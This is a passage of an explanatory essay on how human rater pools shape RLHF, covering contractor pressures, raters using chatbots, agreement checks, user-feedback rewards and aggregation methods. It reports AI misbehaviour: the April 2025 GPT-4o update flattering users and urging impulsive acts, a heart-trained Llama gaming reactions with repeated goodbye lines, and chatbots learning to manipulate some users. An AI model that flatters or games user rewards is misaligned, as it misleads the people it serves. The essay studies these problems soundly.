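Recruiting can be just as hurried. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former content marketer, received an offer from Mercor on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. She accepted and worked until she couldn't stay awake. The job was to evaluate chatbot conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English. It involved judging whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate, which a rater unfamiliar with those users' cultures could easily get wrong.

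Even a company that hires experts may not use their expertise. A worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the recruiters had wanted biologists but that people without advanced degrees did the same work. A developer that describes its pool as "expert" may therefore have few judgments from people who know the subject of the answer.

Until late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google encouraged raters to pass on answers that required expertise they lacked. Its new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. OpenAI, by contrast, generally instructed its InstructGPT raters to skip such tasks.

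In the medical example, suppose that one rater in five knows enough to recognize the error. The flawed reply wins 10% of the time if the other raters skip the comparison, but 58% of the time if everyone rates it, and training then rewards the flawed reply. Google could avoid this by recording accuracy separately from tone and clarity and letting raters leave accuracy blank.

### Raters who use chatbots

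Contractors hired to provide human judgment may use a chatbot to produce it. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted using it for "a little boost" and provided what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said it prohibits such use and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI this way.

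On OpenAI's projects, reviewers check other contractors' work. Their instructions ban AI-detection tools as unreliable, so reviewers must judge suspected AI use by the overall pattern. They may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, because that would make it easier to hide. Warning signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. Contractors therefore have a reason to avoid working too fast as well as too slowly, and a naturally quick worker can look suspicious.

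Time pressure may lead some people to use AI. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target time for writing a stumper fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to make her prompt too hard for them, then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human. This is one person's account, but it links the shorter deadline to AI use more directly than a survey could.

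In 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, according to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions.

In their own survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers had observed AI use. This figure counts researchers who saw at least one case, not the share of workers who used AI. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had seen it, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting it. Of the 44 researchers, 41 had anticipated the problem and 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning. After finding AI use,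 57% excluded the affected responses, while 14% included them without special treatment.

These estimates concern written text. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, then clicks its choice, leaves no wording for a reviewer to examine. Chatbot use could be more common for preference comparisons than for writing because it is harder to detect, or less common because clicking takes little effort.

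AI use can make a pool's labels better or worse. In *JuICE*, a model pointed out many cultural and language errors that native raters had not marked, and the raters later agreed that these were errors. But raters who consult the same chatbot also share its mistakes. Suppose that the raters in the medical example catch the error in 40% of judgments, so the flawed reply wins 46% of comparisons. If a fifth of the raters then let one chatbot choose for them and it prefers the flawed reply, the win rate rises to 57%. If the chatbot prefers the correct reply, the win rate falls to 37%. The developer would think the raters had all judged independently, although a fifth of the judgments came from one model.

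### Random and deliberately bad ratings

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox about sabotaging the training. The contractor said they either "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" or pick the worst output on purpose. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

In a large pool, that doubt is probably justified. Suppose that 300 raters share the work equally and each choose the better answer 60% of the time. If one of them reverses every choice, the better answer's win rate drops from 60% to 59.9%. Choosing at random would lower it half as much. The effect is much larger in a small group. If one of only three raters for Bengali prompts reverses every choice, the win rate on those prompts falls from 60% to 53%.

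Saboteurs can only reverse judgments about faults they notice, so they mainly weaken the penalty for visible errors. The worse answer would start to win only if more than half of the ratings came from saboteurs like this contractor. A coordinated group could concentrate on particular prompts or topics, but the contractor described acting alone.

### What quality checks reward

Vendors need to detect raters who click at random or hand their work to a chatbot. Speed and agreement with other raters are easy to measure, but checks based on them may discourage a careful rater from reporting a fault that others have missed.

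There is good evidence of agreement-based checks on raters. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with its researchers. According to one worker, Telus scores raters every week on special quality-control tasks. Raters who fail such checks can lose pay. Of the respondents to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 31% had been suspended, and 88% of these received no pay during the suspension.

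A former Outlier worker who was an expert in business said that a reviewer without that expertise marked down their response, and they had to appeal. Managers often discouraged appeals, saying that it was "a numbers game" and that people should raise their average by doing more good work. This account shows that a system can penalize an expert based on a non-expert's review, but not that the expert was right or later kept quiet about faults.

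Whether raters keep quiet has to be inferred, but the medical example shows their incentive to do so. Suppose raters catch the error in 10% of judgments, so a random colleague picks the flawed reply 64% of the time. A rater who notices the error will match that colleague 36% of the time by choosing the correct reply and 64% of the time by choosing the flawed one. If half of the raters who noticed the error chose the flawed reply to match their colleagues, it would win about 69% of comparisons. At an optimization strength of 5, it would then make up 84% of answers after training, compared with 66% if everyone chose honestly.

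The incentive reverses when the error is easier to see. If raters catch it in 40% of judgments, a random colleague picks the correct reply 54% of the time, so honesty is also the better way to match others. The reversal happens when raters catch the error in one third of judgments, which is also when training starts to penalize it. Agreement checks therefore reinforce the pool's existing preference for either the correct reply or the flawed one.

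Raters may not behave this way. They can't see their colleagues' choices, and many take pride in their work. Unclear standards could weaken the incentive, since raters who don't know how the company scores them can't easily adapt to the scoring. But unclear standards could also make raters more cautious, particularly if they have already lost work without explanation.

When raters are checked against reference answers, a rater who catches an error passes only if the person who wrote the references caught it too. Otherwise, that rater fails, and those who overlooked the error are more likely to pass.

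A company can also lose its most observant raters even if nobody changes their answers. Suppose one rater in ten always notices the medical error and the others never do. On these comparisons, the observant raters agree with a random colleague 39% of the time, and the others do so 56% of the time. If the company dismisses the tenth of its raters with the lowest agreement, it will remove exactly those who notice the error. The flawed reply's win rate then rises from 64% to 70%, and its share of answers after training rises from 66% to 88%. In practice, most tasks contain more obvious faults or none, and agreeing with colleagues on those tasks would give the observant raters some protection from dismissal.

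## Ratings from the users of deployed chatbots

Users who click thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer are also raters, though no company hired or trained them. They have no target time to meet and can't lose work for disagreeing with other raters. They also have a stake in the answer, because they asked the question. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, and someone who has to ask about a drug dose can rarely tell whether the reply is right.

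Users also decide whether to rate anything. In Meta's AI assistant, they can press and hold a message to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts tend to cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI, and users often add one when they say goodbye. A reward based on hearts therefore reflects a small and unusual sample of what the assistant does.

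Unlike a preference comparison, a heart also doesn't show that one answer beat another. Suppose a correct medical reply gets a heart from 0.1% of its readers, while a more assured but wrong reply gets one from 0.2% of the readers who miss the error and from none who notice it. The wrong reply gets hearts at a higher rate unless at least half of its readers notice the error. Those who notice may close the chat, which looks the same in the data as indifference. A thumbs-down would record their objection, but only if they click it.

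A chatbot trained on user feedback may also learn to manipulate only the few users who reward manipulation, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user ratings is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went out on April 24 and 25, 2025, and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

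Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Before launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against the favorable results, and it decided to launch the update.

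By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a poor check on the thumbs data because both measured what users liked at the time. If users enjoy flattery or fail to recognize it, a reward based on their ratings encourages it, and the flattering model then passes a test based on their ratings. The expert testers were a different pool, and some noticed a problem, although they couldn't name it.

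OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to block future launches over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to add tests for sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

OpenAI could not say how much the thumbs data had contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined. It believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account describes a version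 trained without the thumbs reward, which would be needed to measure that reward's effect.

Memory is another plausible cause. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before that user's message. The share of replies that agreed when they should have objected rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. The test involved no ratings, since the models received no new training.

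### Changing only the weight on users' reactions

Meta's experiment with hearts comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions.

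In a live test, the two versions trained for hearts received 9.7% and 28% more of them than the version that wasn't. Both scored lower on safety and helpfulness, and helpfulness fell more in the version that gave hearts more weight. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which exploit people's habit of adding a heart at the end of a chat.

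The heart predictor also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

This experiment shows that putting moderate weight on a rare reaction can change a model's manner and make it less helpful by the standards of paid raters. It doesn't show that thumbs data caused the problems with GPT-4o, because a bubbly tone isn't the same as endorsing a false belief.

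Another Meta team was more cautious when training AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes. Although the explicit goal was to keep people engaged, the team found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward and relied on trained annotators. It used predictions of two user signals, a thumbs-up and a continued conversation, only to help select training examples.

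### How people rate advice that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested whether people like sycophantic advice and how it affects their judgment. In one experiment, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. In another, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite.

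The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment in which half of the participants believed a person had written the reply. The table gives the estimated effect of a supportive reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
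|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People trusted replies less when they thought an AI had written them, but those replies influenced their judgment just as much. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair, and others described the disapproving version that way about as often. This suggests they didn't recognize the flattery, so they could hardly have penalized it.

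These experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so the results may partly reflect people's dislike of being told off. In the live chats, the AI also condemned or approved of participants regardless of what they had done, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have been right.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled versions of GPT-4o: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. Participants were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

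The effect on judgment looks weaker when a sycophantic AI is compared with a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. The sycophantic AI made participants no more certain of their views than the neutral one did, and it had no significant effect on their intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, it didn't make them more likely to blame the other person in a conflict. Part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from disapproving replies, which could have made people reconsider. But Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral AI may be mildly sycophantic in practice.

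These findings complicate OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Meta's users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week, so immediate ratings and retention can favor the same behavior. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also more willing to return to the sycophantic AI. In the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by it, but their satisfaction with real-world social interactions was slightly lower than the neutral group's (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). A company that counted returning users could detect the greater willingness to return but not the lower social satisfaction.

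Asking users a different question might help. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred a chatbot's original responses to those of a retrained version when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's responses more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

### Whether people who write the prompt reward agreement more

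Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and policies when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They assume that raters favor answers that match their own beliefs. A user who states a misconception in a prompt usually believes it, so if the same user rates the answers, the one that repeats the misconception will look correct. An independent rater may not share the belief and is therefore less likely to favor that answer.

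The medical example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose one person in five holds a misconception and everyone else recognizes it as an error. If only the users who stated the misconception rate the answers, none of them detects the error, and the flawed reply wins 70% of comparisons. If independent raters judge the same answers, 80% of them detect the error, and the flawed reply wins only 22%. But if almost everyone holds the misconception, changing raters makes little difference.

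The argument doesn't cover raters who like supportive answers whatever they believe, since they could reward them in a stranger's conversation too.

No one appears to have published a direct test of the conjecture. Researchers would need to have the people who wrote a set of prompts and a group of strangers judge the same answers, then train a reward model on each group's labels. Sharma and colleagues used a regression to find a preference for agreement among raters who wrote their own prompts, but they had no independent raters for comparison.

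Cheng and colleagues' experiments hint at the opposite. Making the reply supportive raised its quality rating more when people read about an imagined conflict than when they discussed their own. This is weak evidence, because the participants who read about a conflict were asked to imagine being the poster, and reading one reply is very different from a live chat.

### What wins on LMArena

Anyone can visit LMArena, write their own prompts and vote between two answers, usually from different models. People who seek out a site for comparing chatbots may differ from people who use a chatbot at work, and a vote doesn't show whether the voter knew the subject. Movva and colleagues found that these voters tend to vote against refusals.

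Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether they also favor agreement. An AI grader found claims in users' messages, judged whether each was valid, and scored how far each answer agreed with it. The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test cases. They applied it to LMArena and two other datasets:

| | Winner agreed more | Equal | Winner agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
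| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider this preference for agreeable answers weak, and much of it was harmless. On LMArena, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 14 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim, where agreeing is correct. But the advantage was larger in some of the cases where agreement could do the most harm. It was 23 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, and it rose from 8 points for low-stakes claims to 16 for high-stakes ones.

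The table seems to fit the conjecture about prompt authors. Raters wrote the prompts in the first two datasets, while Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues' dataset, mixes prompts from its raters with pre-written ones, as *PLURAL* (2026) explains. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

However, the datasets also differ in their answers, instructions and countries, any of which could explain the gap. Results also differ between the two datasets with self-written prompts. In Anthropic's data, agreeing with an invalid claim about morals or relationships gave an answer an advantage of only 3 points. Anthropic's raters were paid to write prompts and may not have believed everything they typed, which would make authorship a weaker sign of belief. Comparing the two kinds of prompt within Community Alignment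 would remove some of these differences, but the prompts themselves would still differ.

### What users know that outside raters have to guess

For many questions, the person who asked is the best judge of the answer. A user who wants a short, blunt email to a landlord knows whether the draft suits the situation, but OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily have to guess what a stranger wanted. Han and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF optimizes for preferences that researchers define, because paid raters follow the researchers' guidelines, while users have their own goals and values.

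Komatani and colleagues found that participants in a dialogue and outside annotators perceived it quite differently, according to *Online vs Offline* (2024). In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues had outside raters judge transcripts of people getting recommendations from a chatbot. The raters' scores for many separate qualities largely reflected one overall impression. Such raters may be able to tell whether a conversation went well but not whether the user trusted the system.

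A user who runs a suggested command also learns whether it works, while an outside rater may never try it. But a thumbs-up given before running the command doesn't reflect whether it worked, and a person who follows bad medical advice may never connect it with the result. User feedback is therefore most useful on intent, tone and results that people can see for themselves, and least useful on facts they had to ask about.

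### Finding the users who choose carefully

Even a user who could judge an answer may click without reading it. Companies can test paid raters with questions whose answers are known, but they can't choose what their users ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose another way to identify careless users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. If one comes from a stronger model, attentive users should pick it more often than users who click at random:

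P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random choice to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a user who picks the stronger model 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5. An algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimate of how attentiveness varies across users. The developer can then discard the least attentive users' choices.

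Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version by 1 to 6 percentage points in their main experiments. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then look alike.

Real users would be harder to sort by how carefully they rate. After 50 comparisons, a user who has picked the stronger model 62% of the time could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 49% to 75%. That range includes both the rate expected from random choices and the rate expected from a fully attentive user. Someone who rarely responds to requests for comparisons would take a long time to complete even 50.

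Attentive users may also lack the knowledge to spot errors. In the simulation, a single reward model made all the careful choices, so every attentive user had the same blind spots and filtering could not reveal them. The tests also assumed that μ was the same for everyone. A pharmacist who asks mostly about drugs might find that the stronger model writes better but gets doses wrong just as often as the weaker one, and so choose each model half of the time. The formula would give this pharmacist an attentiveness of zero. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies, which could keep the pharmacist from being scored as inattentive if enough other users in the same group also noticed the wrong doses.

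## Tests of different ways to build and use a rater pool

### Adding raters

A developer who suspects that raters are missing errors can ask several people to judge each answer, but how much this helps depends on how the developer combines their verdicts. Suppose each of three raters has an independent 20% chance of noticing a fault. At least one of them notices it 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³), but a majority notices it only 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single rater. If each rater's chance is 60%, a majority notices the fault 64.8% of the time.

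| Each rater notices the fault | At least one of three | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 64.8% | 75.3% |

Majority voting helps to detect a fault only when most raters can see it. When most can't, a larger panel makes things worse.

The threshold is lower for preference comparisons, because raters who miss an error sometimes choose the correct reply anyway. In the medical example, voting helps when the detection share is above one third and does harm below it. At a detection share of 20%, the flawed reply wins 58% of single judgments and 62% of three-person votes. At an optimization strength of 5, training on the individual labels would raise the flawed reply's share of answers from 10% to 36%, and training on the majority labels would raise it to 56%.

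A developer could instead send an answer for review whenever any rater objects. This catches far more faults but also raises more false alarms. If each rater wrongly flags 14% of sound answers, as Denecke and Gabarron's participants did, three independent raters will together flag 36% of sound answers. The reviewer also has to be able to recognize the fault.

Real raters don't make independent mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. If every rater had been equally likely to err on every sentence, independently of the others, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The raters probably tended to make mistakes on the same sentences, and adding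 more raters helps little on those.

### Letting a chosen jury decide

A majority vote discards the minority's judgments, including those of any rater who caught an error. Several methods keep these judgments. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new item. A developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example by gender, race and political affiliation. The system draws 100 matching juries from the dataset's raters, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages.

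The researchers tested the system on social media comments that about 17,000 people had rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard model, which makes the same prediction for every rater, was off from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version that used only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, and the full model, which also modeled individual raters, was off by 0.61. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. As Orlikowski and colleagues also found, a rater's own past labels were much more informative than their demographics.

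Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries, and analyzed 16 of these juries. Compared with the original data, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. On average, they reversed the standard model's verdict on 13.6% of comments, mostly the more divisive ones. The reversals show that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were more accurate, since there is no agreed right answer on which comments are toxic.

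To catch factual errors in answers about drugs, a developer could give pharmacists most of the seats on the jury. This would work only if the developer knew that pharmacists were needed and the dataset included pharmacists who had judged enough similar answers for the model to learn what they notice. No jury drawn from the dataset will catch a kind of error that nobody in it ever noticed.

### Reward models that record disagreement

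Other methods build disagreement into the reward model. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) first looked at why raters disagree. They found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. For HelpSteer2, they obtained individual ratings that the public version leaves out. In samples of these conflicts they examined by hand, the most common cause was how long or detailed the answers were. Factual errors and similar failures contributed to only 14% of the MultiPref conflicts and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

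Their reward model gives each answer an average reward and a spread. Training adjusts both so that the model predicts what share of raters will call a comparison a tie, a slight preference or a strong one. On MultiPref, it predicted preferences as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66%) and was better at recognizing comparisons that divided raters. Given one such comparison and one on which raters agreed, it identified the divisive one 61.5% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

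A success rate of 61.5% is a weak warning signal, and most of the comparisons flagged will reflect differences of taste. A developer who sent every divisive comparison to an expert would pay mainly for opinions on length and formatting. Predictions of disagreement may also be least reliable where disagreement is greatest. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the models' estimates clustered around the middle of the scale and were too low for the most disputed items.

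A single average and spread also can't show that raters split into two groups. Suppose 80% of raters give an answer 4 points and the 20% who noticed an error give it 0. The average is 3.2, a score that no one gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that can represent both groups. It refines random noise step by step into a score, and repeats this many times to produce a set of scores. These scores can cluster around several values, and did so more often when human raters disagreed more.

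In this example, a cautious developer could use the score at the tenth percentile, which is 0, so that the error lowers the answer's score as much as if every rater had noticed it. Wang and colleagues report that cautious scoring of this general kind improved their reward model's decisions, and that training a policy on it gave better results. But the tenth percentile would still be 4 if fewer than a tenth of raters noticed the error. It would also be 0 if a fifth of raters had merely disliked the answer's style.

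The data must contain the disagreement. One version of the diffusion model learned from 273,000 comparisons that recorded only a winner, so the researchers scored every winning answer one point above the loser. Such data doesn't show how many other people would have chosen differently.

### Margins and multiple reward models

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, addressed this gap with simulated raters. They had a Llama model judge each training comparison ten times and used the votes to calculate a margin:

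m = |votes for answer A − 5| / 5

A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a 9–1 split gives 0.8, and a 5–5 split gives 0. The reward model then minimizes

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A larger margin pushes the two rewards further apart. The researchers compared the results with human estimates of how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on questions with several acceptable answers, but stayed at about 0.80 on questions with one correct answer.

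Basing the margin on how strongly simulated raters agree with each other could even make factual mistakes worse, because the margin doesn't depend on whether they agree with the human label. If a person chose the flawed reply and all ten simulated raters preferred the correct one, the margin would be 1, and training would push the flawed reply's reward further above the correct one's. A developer could avoid this by checking which reply the simulated raters preferred and having someone review any conflict with the human label.

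In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined four specialized reward models to handle conflicting labels from raters who apply different criteria. They tested this only on simulated robot tasks, where it had the best average results in all three sets. The weight on each model depends on the robot's behavior, not on who is rating it, so the system still has to give a single reward when two people disagree about the same behavior.

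### Sending comparisons to experts or AI

Experts are expensive, so a developer may want to save them for the comparisons where they make a difference. Suppose that crowd raters catch the medical error in 10% of judgments and experts catch it in 80%. Experts would have to judge a third of the comparisons that contain this error to raise the share of errors caught to the break-even point of one third. If they judged a random tenth of all comparisons, the share would reach only 17%. The developer therefore needs to pick out the comparisons that need an expert, which is hard because a well-disguised error looks like an easy case to a crowd rater.

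*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024), which introduced MultiPref, is about learning which comparisons to send to people and which to AI. Jha's analysis of MultiPref found that expert and crowd labels differed about as often when the two answers came from closely matched models (48.1% of comparisons) as when one model was much better (51.4%). These figures include comparisons on which a pool was split, but they give no reason to think that sending experts the comparisons between closely matched models would find the labels that experts would change.

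Jain and colleagues divided the work between people and AI according to the AI's confidence. Their AI fact-checker searched the web for evidence and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, the crowd's majority verdict replaced the AI's.

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd majority, all 1,918 sentences | 80.6% |
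| AI, all sentences | 87.7% |
| AI, the 280 low-confidence sentences | 60.5% |
| Crowd majority, the same 280 sentences | 71.3% |
| Crowd on those 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% |

The combination was significantly more accurate than the AI alone, though the researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. About 205 verdicts were still wrong. The crowd made roughly 80 of these errors, and the AI made the other 125 when it was confident. No person checked those 125 verdicts, so better human raters could not have corrected them. To find such errors, the developer would have to send people a random sample of the sentences on which the AI was confident.

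### Recruiting for diversity and balancing groups

A more diverse pool is more likely to include someone who recognizes a particular fault. If one rater in twenty would notice that a phrase is disrespectful to older Koreans, a random panel of three includes such a person only 14% of the time. A developer who knows about the problem can reserve a seat for someone with the relevant background. But under majority vote, the other two members can still outvote that person every time, so recruiting for diversity does little about such faults unless the developer also changes how the panel decides.

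A developer can also try to balance groups after collecting the data. Li and colleagues, who had measured how well nine reward models matched different groups in PRISM, tested a method called FaRM. It adjusts a reward model to give more equal scores to answers that language models wrote from different groups' perspectives. A second term in the training objective keeps the model close to its original version.

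For a small Llama reward model, the average gap in agreement between the best- and worst-matched groups fell from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But the model also became worse at its main job:

| Reward model test | Before balancing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 94.5 | 86.1 |

Without the second term, a reward model could achieve perfect equality by giving every answer the same score. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the model had matched poorly and sometimes fell slightly for those it had matched well. The procedure doesn't teach the model to recognize false statements, so the model still rewards errors that every group overlooks. The loss of accuracy could even weaken penalties for errors that the original raters had caught.

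### Filters and the minority that is right

Developers also try to improve a pool by removing careless or dishonest raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters can change many verdicts. However, this filtering doesn't remove raters who consistently miss the same error.

Another common approach is to estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement among raters. Dawid and Skene published the classic version in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right label for each item, estimates how often each rater gives that label, weights the raters accordingly, and repeats until the estimates settle. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites research in which such methods produced good data from non-expert crowds and did better than majority voting. It also cites evidence that disagreement on subjective tasks often reflects real differences in interpretation,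 which a method that estimates a single right label will discard.

These methods can go wrong when only one rater notices an error. Suppose nine raters never notice the medical error and a tenth always does. A majority of the nine chooses the flawed reply about 90% of the time, so the tenth rater agrees with that majority in only 18% of comparisons. The algorithm has no information about which reply is flawed. If its data contained only comparisons like these, it could estimate that the tenth rater usually picks the wrong answer, and then count that rater's vote for the correct reply as evidence for the flawed one.

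Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a way to filter out raters who copy their choices from a chatbot, without needing to know the correct answers. Such raters agree with one another, so ordinary agreement checks may reward them. In the new method, the developer asks a language model to label the same comparisons, then groups the comparisons by the model's label. Within each group, a rater gains a point for agreeing with another rater about the same comparison and loses a point if their label matches that rater's label for a different comparison.

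For example, suppose the AI prefers the first answer in 100 comparisons. Two careful raters each reject the AI's choice 20 times, and 15 of those rejections are on the same comparisons. Their labels match 90% of the time on the same comparison and would match 68% of the time by chance on two different comparisons, so each rater scores the difference, 0.22. A third rater who always copies the AI matches a careful rater 80% of the time whether the comparisons are the same or different, and so scores zero.

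The researchers tested the filter on MultiPref and three offensive-language datasets. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or almost always gave the most common label. On MultiPref, the filter ranked a real rater above a cheater 85% of the time, on average, compared with 70% for the best of the four other methods. On the offensive-language datasets, it beat the best alternative by only one or two percentage points. In some trials, the older methods did worse than chance, tending to rank real raters below cheaters.

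The filter works best when the developer's model is the same one the cheaters used. It also assumes simple forms of cheating, such as copying the AI on some tasks and working honestly on others. The researchers' stronger guarantee covers people who form a judgment and then blend it with the AI's, but they found that it depends on conditions that real data don't meet.

A rater who is right when colleagues are wrong can also get a low score. Suppose a pharmacist shares the 15 rejections above and also rejects the AI's choice in 20 other comparisons because of dosing errors the colleague missed. The pharmacist scores 0.16, while a careful rater who missed those errors scores 0.22. A pharmacist who rejected only those 20 answers would score −0.08, lower than someone who copied every label from the chatbot. A developer who removed the lowest scorers could lose the only person in the pool who can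 catch dosing errors.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

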